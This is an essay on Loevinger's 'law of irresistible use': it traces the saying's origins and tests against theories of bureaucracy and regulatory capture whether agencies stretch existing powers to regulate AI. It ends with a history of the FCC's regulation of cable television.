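# Loevinger's Law of Irresistible Use and AI Regulation: Do Agencies Stretch Existing Tools to Cover AI?

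## Loevinger's remark and how it can be tested

Loevinger's law of irresistible use is a joke that the existence of a government agency proves something needs regulating. Lee Loevinger, a lawyer and former judge, was telling it by October 1967, when he sat on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses broadcasters and oversees telephone companies. The joke resembles the saying that to a man with a hammer, everything looks like a nail.

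Loevinger's remark bears on artificial intelligence because AI products reached the public before most legislatures had written any law about them. The first officials to deal with these products held powers that legislators had written for other purposes: controlling exports, licensing medicines, fining firms that deceive customers, and choosing the government's suppliers. If Loevinger was right, such officials will tend to conclude that AI falls under whatever power they hold, and will use that power whether or not it helps. The record since the 1960s can count for or against this claim about how people in agencies behave, but the joke as Loevinger told it is too loosely worded to test.

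### What Loevinger said

Garson O'Toole, who traced the hammer saying for the website Quote Investigator, found Loevinger's version in a story by Richard Harwood on page A22 of the *Washington Post* of 23 October 1967. Loevinger called "one principle of behavioral science" well established and named it after himself: "if a boy has a hammer, this proves something needs pounding." His version for political science was "if there is a government agency, this proves something needs regulating." Harwood wrote that Loevinger "has said" this, so Loevinger had evidently used the line before, but the first occasion remains unknown.

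The story ran under the headline "FCC Is Divided on Regulating 'Quality'", which suggests that the joke was aimed at attempts to regulate the quality of programs. Loevinger had joined the commission in 1963, taking the seat of Newton Minow, the chairman who called television a "vast wasteland", and he had a low opinion of official attempts to improve it. In *Let's Hear It for the Common Man*, written a few weeks after Loevinger's death in 2004, Reuven Frank recalled a 1966 speech to a trade meeting in which Loevinger said that making a mass medium serve elite taste was "as presumptuous as it is futile".

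Despite his joke, Loevinger believed in some regulation and practised it. Before joining the FCC he ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, and in an interview with Nina Gilden Seavey (1985) he said he suspected that he had then shared the usual view among antitrust lawyers, that regulating a monopoly is "something between ineffective and sham". He also recalled leaving the commission in 1968 with "my complete fill of government bureaucracy". Yet ten weeks after Harwood's story he defended the FCC at length. In *What's Wrong with the FCC?*, which *Variety* published in January 1968 and the journal *ETC.* reprinted in 1969, he called it "a functioning, struggling, imperfect organization" and asked its critics for specifics. One of his own criticisms was of its handling of cable television, which he thought mistaken in several respects. An obituary notice, *Loevinger, Lee 1913-2004*,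 credits him with a key part in setting up the 911 emergency number while he was a commissioner.

### The hammer before Loevinger

The idea had been in print for about five years when Loevinger put his name to it. In February 1962 Abraham Kaplan, a philosopher at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave a banquet speech to a conference of education researchers. A report of the speech that June contains the earliest close match that Quote Investigator found: "Give a boy a hammer and everything he meets has to be pounded." Kaplan called this the law of the instrument. He was talking about research methods, and he argued that a method can be handy, or familiar from a researcher's training, and still be wrong for the problem. He repeated the line in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964) and added that scientists, when they first state a problem, tend to word it so that solving it calls for the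 techniques they happen to be good at. This addition is the part of his argument that matters most for agencies.

The psychologist Abraham Maslow added the nail to the proverb. In *The Psychology of Science* (1966), he described an automatic car wash that cleaned cars beautifully but treated anything else that entered it as a car. He supposed it was tempting, for someone whose only tool is a hammer, "to treat everything as if it were a nail". Maslow is concerned with how people treat a problem rather than, like Kaplan, how they describe it. His version also assumes a person with one tool, but most agencies have several. An official who can sue, publish guidance, demand documents or do nothing is less like the car wash than the proverb implies.

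Loevinger's wording is closer to Kaplan's. It has the boy and the pounding but no nail, and the phrase "behavioral science" also appears in the subtitle of Kaplan's 1964 book. These similarities only hint that Loevinger took the law from Kaplan. He had studied psychology at university, and the psychiatrist Kenneth Mark Colby had printed a version in 1963, so he could have met it in several places. His changes are more interesting than his source. Kaplan's boy *finds* that everything needs pounding, which is an observation about the boy's mind. In Loevinger's version, the hammer *proves* it, and "everything" becomes "something".

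### Three claims in one joke

Taken literally, Loevinger's sentence describes treating an agency's existence as evidence of a need. The legislature did see a need when it set the agency up, but the mistake is to apply that judgement to something the legislators never considered. In *Regulation, Logic, and Ideology* (1979), the Yale law professor Jerry Mashaw thought American transport regulation had developed this way. In his account, the government regulated trucks because it already regulated railways, and when aeroplanes arrived it regulated them as a matter of course. To test whether officials reason this way about AI, one has to read their published justifications and see whether they rest on a harm or on the convenience of using an existing agency.

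Kaplan's claim that a familiar tool shapes how its owner describes a problem calls for different evidence. Suppose a company releases a powerful chatbot. An export-control official will ask who abroad can get hold of it, a consumer-protection lawyer will ask what the company promised its customers, and a medicines regulator will ask whether anybody tested it before sale. These are all sensible questions, but each may leave out something important. Evidence of this would be an agency changing its account of the harm to match its powers, or two agencies describing one product so differently that a reader would hardly recognise it.

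Maslow's claim is that people use tools where they do not fit. Colby had already answered this in 1963, when he wrote that the computer program might be psychology's current hammer, "but it must be tried", because nobody can judge its value without trying it. An agency could make the same argument for applying an old power to a new technology, so a poor fit on the first attempt is weak evidence for Loevinger's law. The evidence is much stronger if the agency keeps using the power after the poor fit has become plain, since "irresistible" has to mean at least that.

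Any of these can be true without the others. A consumer-protection lawyer who sees deception in a chatbot's false promises may simply be right.

### Who starts it, and how far is too far

A hypothetical state lift inspectorate can illustrate the remaining distinctions. Its statute lets it license any machine that carries people between the floors of a building, along with that machine's controls. Its inspectors test cables and brakes once a year. A company begins selling hospitals an AI system that decides which lift goes where.

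If the chief inspector reads about the system and announces that hospitals need a licence for it, the use is self-initiated. If the governor orders the inspectorate to act after a patient dies in a stalled lift, the use is directed, because an elected official ordered it. An order from a president, a minister or a legislature would also count. Loevinger's law is mainly about self-initiated use. A governor who turns to the nearest agency may well have the same habit of mind, but changing the agency's culture or staff would not change the governor's habit.

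Now suppose the inspectorate also demands a licence for the program that draws up the nurses' rota, because it runs on the same computer. That program does not carry people between floors or control a lift, so this would be legal over-extension, the use of a power on something the statute does not cover.

Practical over-extension is the lawful use of a power on a problem it is badly suited to solve. The lift controller falls within the statute, so the licence is lawful. But the inspector tests cables and brakes once a year, and the company rewrites its software every week, so the certificate would give patients no information about the program running the lift.

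The two faults are independent but easy to confuse in argument. An agency can do some good while exceeding its statute, as the inspectorate might by shutting down a dangerous delivery robot it had no power to regulate, or achieve nothing despite staying within its statute for years. A court will normally correct only the legal fault.

### What US law allows

A US federal agency has only the powers that Congress has given it by statute, and a person or company injured by an action that exceeds those powers can usually ask a court to set it aside. Congress writes statutes in broad words, often decades before the thing in dispute exists, so an agency's power depends heavily on who decides what those words mean.

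Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the agency often decided what its statute meant. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had treated a whole factory as one "stationary source" of air pollution, which let an owner add a polluting unit while cutting emissions elsewhere on the site. The Supreme Court upheld this reading. It held that if Congress had directly answered a question, courts must follow that answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they must accept the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable, even if the judges would have chosen another. *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013) applied the same rule to an agency's reading of the limits of its own jurisdiction, which helped agencies that wanted to expand their reach. Mashaw had already found in 1979 that reviewing courts backed the agency in cases of doubt. The courts reasoned that their job was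 to see that Congress's wishes were carried out, and the agency always said it was doing that.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended this arrangement. Herring fishermen had objected to a rule that could make them pay for government observers on their boats, and the Court used their case to overrule *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and can no longer defer to an agency just because the statute is ambiguous. An agency's view can still persuade them, and Congress can still explicitly grant an agency discretion, such as by telling it to adopt "appropriate" rules. The results of older cases decided under *Chevron* also stand.

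The major questions doctrine requires stronger legal authority when the stakes are very large. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court refused to read a little-used section of the air-pollution statute as a power to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal. It held that an agency claiming a power of such economic and political weight needs clear authorisation from Congress, not just a plausible reading of the statute. Judges become suspicious when an agency discovers a sweeping power in an old statute, especially when Congress has considered granting that power and declined. Requiring a federal licence for every large AI model on the basis of a phrase from the 1970s would invite this objection, but fining one firm for one false advertisement would not.

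All of this matters only if somebody sues, and often nobody does. Mashaw noted that agencies sometimes threaten to use powers they do have in order to impose reporting requirements that no statute authorises, and they can build a "voluntary" licensing system the same way. If a company gives in, no court rules on whether the agency had the authority. Congress has also exempted some powers, including export controls, from much of ordinary court review. So the lack of a ruling against an agency is poor evidence that it stayed within its statute.

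### Four questions for every case

These distinctions reduce to four questions:

1. Who moved first?
2. Did the statute reach the thing?
3. Did the tool suit the harm?
4. What stopped or narrowed the extension?

The first needs care with dates and documents, because an agency can lobby for the order that it later obeys, so an extension that looks directed may have begun inside the agency. Mashaw thought that in a country with many established agencies, most of the pressure for new regulatory statutes might come from the agencies themselves.

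To answer the third question, one has to name the harm before judging the tool, and ignore the legal pretext. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people in the United States. Federal officials could act against fraudulent labels but had no power to keep an unsafe new drug off the market. Mashaw recounts that they seized the stock on the theory that the word "elixir" falsely implied alcohol. Seizing the bottles was the right response, even though the legal ground had nothing to do with the poison.

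The fourth question tests the word "irresistible". Quote Investigator lists an 1868 London periodical as a forerunner of the saying. In it, a boy with a hammer and chisel hacks at the doorposts until somebody teaches him "how to keep his activity within bounds". Loevinger's point is much stronger if agencies stop only when a court or a legislature makes them than if they often stop by themselves.

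Loevinger himself saw the danger of a theory that no outcome can disprove. In *What's Wrong with the FCC?* he mocked critics who blamed government both when the FCC regulated badly and when unregulated businesses performed badly. His own law deserves the same suspicion if every agency that acts counts as confirming it and every agency that holds back counts as merely waiting. The strongest evidence against the law would be a pattern of agencies that had an arguable power, came under pressure to use it, and either declined or asked the legislature for a better one. It would also weaken the law if most extensions turned out to be directed from outside. The same is true if most self-initiated extensions proved lawful and reasonably well suited to the harm, because the agencies would then just have been doing their jobs.

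Such refusals do happen. The EPA maintained for years that its statute gave it no power over greenhouse gases from new cars, and that it would not use such a power even if it had one. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court required the agency to reconsider. The law professor Eric Biber, in *The Importance of Resource Allocation in Administrative Law*, observed that scholars had done little to analyze court review of decisions *not* to regulate, despite its importance. Mashaw, whose essay argues that regulation tends to grow, conceded that there are other accounts in which administrators are timid.

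Those stories are hard to collect because a refusal seldom produces a fine, a lawsuit or a headline, and this is the most serious difficulty in testing Loevinger's law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners tried to make the Food and Drug Administration act against the drugs used for lethal injection. Since that case, US courts have presumed that they may not review an agency's decision to leave a power unused. Suppose that forty agencies could each make some claim over a new kind of AI product, and that four do. Anyone who gathers the well-known disputes will find only those four, and may conclude that agencies cannot resist using their powers, although the other thirty-six did. Cases chosen because an agency acted can show who began an extension, whether it was lawful and what ended it, but not how often agencies extend their powers. Measuring that requires a list of agencies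 instead of a list of disputes, and the closest thing to one comes from governments asking their agencies what powers they hold over AI.

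## Why agencies expand, hold back or serve the firms they regulate

Scholars were arguing about what motivates regulators long before AI regulation. Some hold that officials keep extending their powers, out of habit or for gain. Others think officials mostly want to protect the job they already do and will turn down a new one if they can. Still others have long suspected that regulated companies get their way in the end. Loevinger's joke is about the urge to extend powers, so it is less convincing where reluctance or lobbying better explains what agencies have done.

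### Mashaw's progressive logic

Mashaw tried to explain why regulation might keep growing even if nobody involved is greedy, corrupt or incompetent. He thought it could do so simply because people at each stage do their jobs conscientiously.

The process starts in the legislature, after something terrible happens and voters call for a law. The evidence is usually narrow, but legislators define the problem broadly. A toxic fog in Pennsylvania becomes "air pollution", and one unsafe model of car becomes "motor vehicle safety". They have some reason to do this, since the US Constitution forbids laws that punish a named offender or apply retroactively. They also know that one accident is a poor basis for a general policy, so they create an agency to work one out. Opponents usually bargain down its powers and budget.

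The agency's officials must now prevent a repeat of the disaster with limited money, and Mashaw argued that this pushes them towards the cheapest methods. Making companies report information is cheaper than gathering it, and one general rule is cheaper than a hundred separate cases and reaches more people. He gave the example of octane ratings on petrol pumps. If the Federal Trade Commission had to prove at a hearing that an oil company's failure to post the ratings was unfair or deceptive, it could bring few cases. But once a rule requires every company to post them, officials need only show that the sign is missing.

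Mashaw called licensing the best of all possible worlds for administrators. Companies need permission to act, so they bring the agency whatever data it wants, and officials can attach conditions that make later supervision easier.

Officials often do not know how serious a problem is. Mashaw thought they then tend to regulate as if it were serious, because they expect more blame for doing too little than for doing too much. The harm from an unnecessary rule, such as delays and useless paperwork, is hard to document, and people dismiss complaints about it as the usual grumbling of industry. If an agency does nothing after one disaster and a second follows, it looks negligent, or worse. His impression from congressional hearings and audit reports was that legislators criticised agencies for failing to regulate and hardly ever for regulating.

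The courts, in his account, mostly let all this through, though *Loper Bright* has since made that less likely.

Finally, regulation leads to more regulation. Officials who clean up air and water find that the waste ends up on land, so they want to control dumps and land use too. Companies find ways round the rules, so agencies need new ones. Agency heads also like new projects that keep their staff motivated.

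Mashaw called this logic "progressive" but "not inexorable". He thought it rested on a widespread faith that government must be able to get things done, and by 1979 Americans were losing that faith. Airline deregulation is an example he could have used. In 1978, Congress voted to phase out the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of fares and routes. The board's own chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, had campaigned for the change, which theories of agency expansion don't easily explain. The board closed at the end of 1984.

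Mashaw said that he was speculating and that his outline was oversimplified. His longest example, the federal regulation of medicines, fits the outline well, but he chose it for that purpose.

### Niskanen's budget-maximising bureau

Mashaw's officials want to avoid blame, but the economist William Niskanen proposed a more selfish motive. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, Niskanen (1968) assumed that the head of a government bureau seeks the largest possible budget, an idea he developed in a 1971 book. He listed what a bureau head might want, including salary, reputation, power and ease of managing the bureau, and contended that a bigger budget brings more of each. Even a bureau head with idealistic goals needs money to pursue them.

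His other assumption is that a bureau offers the legislature a whole year's activity for a single sum, rather than charging by the item as a shop does. If the legislature has no other supplier, the bureau can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

Suppose a bureau carries out *Q* safety inspections a year, which are worth 100*Q* − *Q*² to the legislature and cost 20*Q* + *Q*². Each extra inspection costs a little more than the last and is worth a little less, because inspectors visit the most dangerous sites first. The next inspection is worth 100 − 2*Q* and costs 20 + 2*Q*. These are equal when *Q* is 20, so any further inspection costs more than it is worth. Twenty inspections are worth 1,600 in total and cost 800, which leaves the public 800 better off.

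A bureau that wants the largest budget will instead offer 40 inspections for 2,400. That is exactly what they cost to carry out and exactly what they are worth to the legislature, which therefore loses nothing by accepting. Output has doubled, and the public's gain of 800 has disappeared. The fortieth inspection costs about 100 and is worth about 20. The bureau does far too many inspections, but an auditor would find no waste because it does each one as cheaply as possible.

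If inspections cost a flat 20 each, the bureau would stop at 50, because the legislature places no value on further inspections and would not pay more for them. The bureau could then collect 2,500 for work that costs 1,000, and would have a strong incentive to hide the difference.

The legislature can't simply ask for 20 inspections and pay 800 if it doesn't know what 20 inspections cost. Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* that, in this model, officials know the true costs and exaggerate the cost of any smaller programme so that the large one looks like the best deal available.

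Later theorists mostly attacked this point. In 1983 Miller and Moe showed that a budget-maximising bureau need not overproduce, because the outcome depends on how the legislature chooses to supervise it. A legislature that makes the bureau quote a price per unit, for instance, can then decide how much to buy. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* (1984), objected that Niskanen's result holds only if the bureau can charge the legislature the most it would pay for each unit. Gill's survey *Formal Models of Legislative/Administrative Interaction* (1995) describes another model, in which a cautious bureau head exaggerates less because legislators can audit the bureau and punish it for lying. This theoretical work shows that Niskanen's conclusion depends on a weak and ignorant legislature, but it does not measure how weak or ignorant real legislatures are.

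The model has also done poorly in empirical tests. In 1989, the economists Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap compared US federal salaries with agency growth and found little sign that people in fast-growing agencies were paid better for it. André Blais and Stéphane Dion, who collected tests of the theory in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), concluded that officials do tend to ask for larger budgets, but that the evidence that they profit from them is weak. So officials may seek larger budgets, even though Niskanen's explanation of why is doubtful.

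The history of US agencies provides a rougher test. Wilson, in *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State* (1975), reported that the Post Office accounted for 86 per cent of the growth in federal civilian employment between 1816 and 1861, as it delivered more mail to more people. After the Second World War the army shrank from over eight million men to half a million. The air force had nearly 24,000 aircraft in 1955 and fewer than 14,000 twenty years later. These declines are awkward for Niskanen, who had named the Department of Defense as a "pure" case of his kind of bureau. Fewer aircraft do not prove a smaller budget, since each one cost more, but Wilson's main point was that presidents set the total budget and the generals had to accept it.

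Niskanen's explanation has a more basic problem when applied to regulators, because most of the cost of a regulation falls on the companies that must obey it and never appears in the agency's budget. A commission can claim authority over a whole industry by publishing a rule, without hiring anyone. An agency could therefore confirm Loevinger's law while its budget stayed flat. Mashaw's explanation, in which officials push work onto other people *because* they are short of money, suits regulatory agencies much better.

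### Wilson and the jobs that agencies refuse

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist at Harvard, wrote in *The Investigators* (1978), his study of the FBI and the federal drug agency, that agency heads' dominant motive is the desire for autonomy, "and not for large budgets, new powers, or additional ...". The New York Sun's *James Q. Wilson Offers Warning On Mueller & Co* includes the passage. By autonomy he meant the ability to act independently of the people with authority to constrain the agency. A new task can threaten this by bringing new critics and overseers, and perhaps a chance to fail in public.

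James Q. Wilson's 1989 book *Bureaucracy* gives many examples of officials turning down money or programmes, which makes no sense if the budget is what they care about. A policy consultant who writes as davekasten collected several of them in a review. The FBI did not want money for drug investigations, because nobody can solve drug trafficking the way they can solve a kidnapping. The Agriculture Department tried to give away the food stamp programme, which made up two thirds of its budget. Military services accepted smaller budgets in return for less oversight by the Pentagon.

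Staff at the Social Security Administration had cheered longer opening hours when their job was getting pensions to old people, but they hated deciding who was disabled enough to receive benefits. The agency missed deadlines as morale collapsed. Congress had imposed the task, so the case shows how an agency may perform badly when it cannot refuse work. It also suggests that officials may welcome new work that resembles their old work and resist work that doesn't, in which case autonomy would not always lead them to refuse. Wilson chose his examples to show how much agencies differ, and they can't be used to estimate how common refusal is.

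Wilson had also made an exception for regulators. In the 1975 essay, he expected a regulatory agency to "broaden the range and domain of its authority", for reasons close to Mashaw's. Sometimes the agency is repairing the damage from its own rules. If a utilities commission sets a price too low, the company lets its service get worse, and customers then demand that the commission regulate quality as well. Sometimes the agency stretches a vague phrase in the statute, or the regulated companies themselves want protection from a competitor. Wilson allowed for exceptions, and noted with pleasure that the Federal Power Commission had produced proposals to deregulate much of the price of natural gas. He also thought that officials held so much discretion because elected politicians had decided to give it to them, and that the "imperialistic designs of the bureaus themselves" were not enough to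 explain it. If this also holds for AI, much of what looks like agencies seeking power will turn out to be directed use.

Niskanen reviewed Wilson's *Bureaucracy* in Reason's *Getting Down to Details*. He replied that his theory was about the relationship between governments and bureaus in general, as economics is about markets, not particular firms. He also complained that Wilson offered "almost as many explanations as facts". The complaint is fair, because if officials may act from a wish for autonomy, from professional pride or because they are overworked, a clever writer can explain any decision after the event. The autonomy theory is useful for AI regulation only if one says beforehand which agencies should find the work unattractive.

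### Regulation for the benefit of the regulated

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". If a rule costs 100 million households a dollar each per year in higher prices and gives the money to ten companies, each company gains $10 million a year and will hire lobbyists to keep the rule. Hardly any household will write a letter over a dollar. Stigler thought companies want the state to give them subsidies, fix prices, and hold back newcomers and substitute products. He tested the idea on the weight limits American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. The limits were generally looser where many farmers owned lorries, and tighter where lorries competed more directly with the railways.

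*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI and warns that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

In 1976, Sam Peltzman explained why an industry seldom gets everything it wants. A politician needs support from companies and votes from their customers. Cutting the price slightly below the level that maximizes the companies' profit costs them almost nothing and pleases customers, so a sensible politician makes the cut. The regulated price therefore ends up between the competitive price and the monopoly price. So an AI company's complaints about a rule are not evidence that it had no influence on the rule. The company may have got most of what it wanted and be complaining about the rest.

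Capture is too easy to allege, since nearly every rule helps somebody. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone alleging capture should first say what the public interest requires, specifically enough for others to dispute it. They should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted. Finally, they should show that the industry intended this shift and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it. Under this standard, a rule that suits the largest AI company does not count as capture unless the company pushed for it and it harmed the public.

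Carpenter also described "corrosive capture," in which an industry uses its influence to weaken or remove regulation. In Stigler's theory, companies want a strong regulator that keeps out their competitors, but companies that face no serious competitors may prefer no regulator. This complicates the search for agencies that held back, because an agency that leaves a power unused may be guarding its autonomy, or industry may have persuaded it not to act.

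### Capture in AI policy

At the beginning of 2024, few people who followed US AI policy thought it had been captured. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews that January and February, mostly with Americans. The interviewees came from Congress, universities, research organisations, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI models. They worried much more about weak rules, or none, than about rules that would shut out competitors. Only three brought up companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two played it down. One said that AI developers had yet to commercialise their products successfully, which now looks dated. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a single model could cost a billion dollars.

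When asked how companies exert influence, interviewees mentioned setting the agenda in 15 interviews and direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13. Academic research came up in 10, control over information in 9, and donations in only 4. Wei and colleagues had shown each interviewee a table of possible channels before asking, which may have affected the counts. Neither the United States nor Europe was yet enforcing any general-purpose AI rules. The interviews show how hard it is to meet Carpenter and Moss's first requirement. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than 7.

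Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 ways companies can bend regulation and looked for them in 100 news articles about the last negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common were attempts to shape the public argument, such as claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and breaches or disputed readings of existing law. They see capture as an emergency, but say that they did not measure how far it has gone. Their idea of capture is also much broader than Carpenter and Moss's, since a company can break copyright law without capturing a regulator.

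Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined a narrower route to influence. US agencies usually invite written comments before they make a rule, and companies might use these to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and checked what evidence each cited. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses. They found little support for the idea that comments *alone* let industry control what regulators know. However, trade associations, which often speak for industry, cited more law and government documents than individual companies did, so they may do some of this work on companies' behalf. Companies can also persuade officials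 in informal conversations, without citing any evidence.

Tran and colleagues mention an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two thirds of the places where they cited a public comment. The analyst argues that agencies acknowledge comments to protect themselves in court while keeping control of the policy, which sounds like Wilson's description of officials.

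Groups other than AI companies also have a motive to influence AI regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists teachers, doctors, lawyers, financial firms and media companies among those whose interests AI threatens, and argues that a central AI regulator would be exposed to pressure from beyond the industry it regulates. Such pressure could distort the rules as badly as capture by the regulated industry. The *Framework* also observes that large technology companies have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of asking for new ones. Researchers who study only new AI laws would miss this.

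### What each theory expects

The lift inspectorate from the earlier example has to decide what to do about the AI system that sends hospital lifts to different floors. If Mashaw is right, the inspectors will read their statute broadly, prefer licensing to individual lawsuits, and probably claim authority over the nurses' rota program too. They will do this even if nobody has been hurt, because they would look bad if someone were. If Stigler is right, the decision will depend on what the largest maker of lift software wants. The inspectorate may adopt that company's existing safety tests as the legal standard, or exempt software altogether if the company would rather have no standard. If Wilson's autonomy theory is right, the chief inspector will say that the office knows about cables and brakes, and suggest that the hospital regulator deal with the AI system.

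Observers can look for the same three patterns in how agencies respond to frontier AI, but a licensing scheme for AI models would fit both the expansion theory and the capture theory. Officials would get what Mashaw thought they most want, and large developers could gain as well. Suppose a licence requires testing and legal work costing $20 million. A company with $10 billion in sales would spend 0.2 per cent of its sales on the licence, while a start-up with $40 million in sales would spend half. Wilson described the same effect on a small bakery that cannot afford to comply with rules written for large ones and has to sell out to a competitor that can.

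Sincere safety campaigners may help such a scheme without meaning to favour anyone. Economists call this "bootleggers and Baptists", after the smugglers who profited from bans on Sunday alcohol sales and the churches that campaigned for them. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that campaigners get lawmakers used to thinking about a new technology in terms of harms and controls, and that industry lobbyists can then turn the resulting rules to their advantage. This could happen with AI, but critics could say the same of any safety rule, including a necessary one, and the campaigners may be right about the danger.

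The details of a scheme and the timing of companies' support for it can help distinguish the explanations. An exemption for small developers would be evidence against capture by the large ones, but officials who want to expand their authority might resist it because it would exclude part of the industry. Expansion is the better explanation if the largest developers turn against a licence and officials pursue it anyway. Capture is more likely if officials drop the plan as soon as those developers object, although Carpenter and Moss would still ask for proof that the objection caused the decision and that the decision harmed the public.

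Under Wilson's theory, officials have a reason not to want the power to license AI models. If an agency licenses a model that then helps someone cause a disaster, the agency can be blamed for approving it. Mashaw thought that fear of blame makes officials regulate, but the same fear could make them leave approval to somebody else when they do not understand what they are approving.

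## The Federal Communications Commission: cable television, computers and AI

The Communications Act of 1934, which created the FCC, did not mention cable television, computers connected to telephone lines, or AI. The agency has had to decide what to do about each. It took control of cable, left computing almost entirely alone, and has changed its approach to AI with each administration. Because the agency and much of its statute are the same in all three cases, comparing them makes it easier to see what else leads officials to use a power.

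### Cable television, from refusal to control

Cable television began as "community antenna television". A company put up a tall aerial where reception was good and ran wires from it to homes in towns where mountains or distance blocked the signal. Local broadcasters had little reason to object until cable companies began using microwave relays to bring in stations from distant cities. A small station sells advertisers access to its local audience, and it has less to sell if that audience can watch the same programme on a station from Denver.

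Broadcasters asked the FCC for protection from cable television, and in 1959 it refused. It reasoned that cable companies were not broadcasters, because they sent nothing over the air. It also reasoned that they were not common carriers, businesses such as telephone companies that must carry anybody's messages for a fee, because the cable company rather than the customer chose what went down the wire. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's account in *United States v. Southwestern Cable Co.* (1968), the FCC said that it "did not intend to regulate CATV" (cable television) and would rather recommend a law to Congress. A Senate bill on the subject failed by one vote in 1960.

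Seven years later, the FCC was regulating every cable system in the country. If it had not begun doing so, the case would be strong evidence against Loevinger's law.

The FCC began regulating cable television through its undisputed power to license microwave relays, which used radio. The Carter Mountain Transmission Corporation wanted a licence for a relay that would carry distant stations to cable systems in three Wyoming towns. The only television station in Riverton, one of those towns, objected that the competition might close it down. In 1962 the FCC refused the licence unless the cable system agreed to carry the local station and not to duplicate its programmes, and an appeals court upheld the decision. In 1965 the FCC made similar conditions a general rule for all cable systems fed by microwave. In 1966 it extended its rules to systems that used only an aerial and wires, and so needed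 no FCC licence. It also barred cable companies from bringing distant stations into the hundred largest television markets unless they could justify this at a hearing.

The test case came from San Diego, where the broadcaster Midwest Television complained that cable companies were importing stations from Los Angeles. Pending hearings, the FCC barred the companies from expanding beyond the areas they already served by 15 February 1966. An appeals court held that the FCC had no authority to do so, but the Supreme Court reversed in June 1968, the month Loevinger's term ended.

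The Communications Act applies to "all interstate and foreign communication by wire or radio", and the Court thought cable plainly fitted those words. It still had to find a power to regulate cable, since the Act set out detailed powers only over businesses such as broadcasters and common carriers. It held that the FCC could regulate cable as far as this was "reasonably ancillary" to its job of regulating television broadcasting. Congress had told the FCC to spread broadcasting service fairly across the country, and the FCC could not do this if cable companies undermined the stations it licensed. The FCC had asked Congress for this authority and failed to get it, but this did not trouble the Court, which took the requests as signs of uncertainty and a wish for guidance. The Court gave Congress's refusals much more weight half a century later, in *West Virginia v. EPA*.

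### How far "ancillary" stretched

In 1969 the FCC went beyond protecting local stations and ordered cable systems with more than 3,500 subscribers to produce programmes of their own. Midwest Video, a cable operator unrelated to the San Diego broadcaster, sued, and in 1972 the Supreme Court upheld the rule by five votes to four. Justice Brennan, writing for four of the five, repeated the "reasonably ancillary" test that the Court had set in 1968. Chief Justice Burger cast the fifth vote but wrote that the FCC's position "strains the outer limits" of its jurisdiction.

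The FCC had suspended the rule during the lawsuit. After winning, it never enforced the rule and repealed it in 1974. This fits poorly with Loevinger's claim that agencies cannot resist using their powers.

In 1976 the FCC tried a different approach, requiring larger cable systems to build at least 20 channels and open some of them to the public, schools, local government and paying outsiders. Midwest Video sued again and this time won, by six votes to three. The Court held in 1979 that a company obliged to carry other people's material is a common carrier, and the Act forbids the FCC to treat broadcasters as common carriers. Because the FCC's power over cable existed only to support its regulation of broadcasting, the FCC could not use that power to impose on cable what Congress had ruled out for broadcasting.

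By then the FCC was coming to doubt the whole policy. In 1977 an appeals court had struck down the FCC's limits on films and sport on pay cable, finding too little evidence of the harm they were meant to prevent. The FCC then found in its own economic inquiry that distant stations carried on cable took few viewers from local ones, and in 1980 it dropped its limits on carrying them. Congress gave cable its own part of the statute in 1984, 25 years after the FCC first asked for a law.

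### Whom the cable rules protected

No president or legislature ordered the FCC to regulate cable, so this was self-initiated use, though broadcasters had been asking for it for years. Broadcasters gained a great deal from the 1966 rules, which kept new competition out of the cities where most Americans lived while cable was growing quickly.

That alone does not prove capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard, and the FCC's refusal in 1959 counts against it, since a captured agency would presumably have agreed. The FCC also had a public purpose. Congress had passed a law in 1962 to help new stations on the UHF channels, which many television sets could not receive, and officials feared that cable would ruin those stations before they found an audience. But the FCC imposed the limits before it had good evidence of harm and kept them for 14 years, which points towards capture. The later rules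 on producing programmes and opening channels look more like expansion, because broadcasters had little to gain from a cable industry with its own programmes. So the FCC probably acted both to protect broadcasters, mainly in the 1960s, and to expand its own authority, more visibly in the 1970s.

The rules also did not fit the broadcasters' most reasonable complaint well, that cable companies paid nothing for the programmes they relayed. A week after *Southwestern Cable*, the Supreme Court held that copyright law did not require them to pay. The FCC had no power over copyright, so it restricted which stations cable could carry. Congress dealt with the complaint directly in 1976 by making cable companies pay a fee set by law. The FCC's restrictions were practical over-extension of the kind Maslow's proverb describes, and Congress was partly at fault for taking so long.

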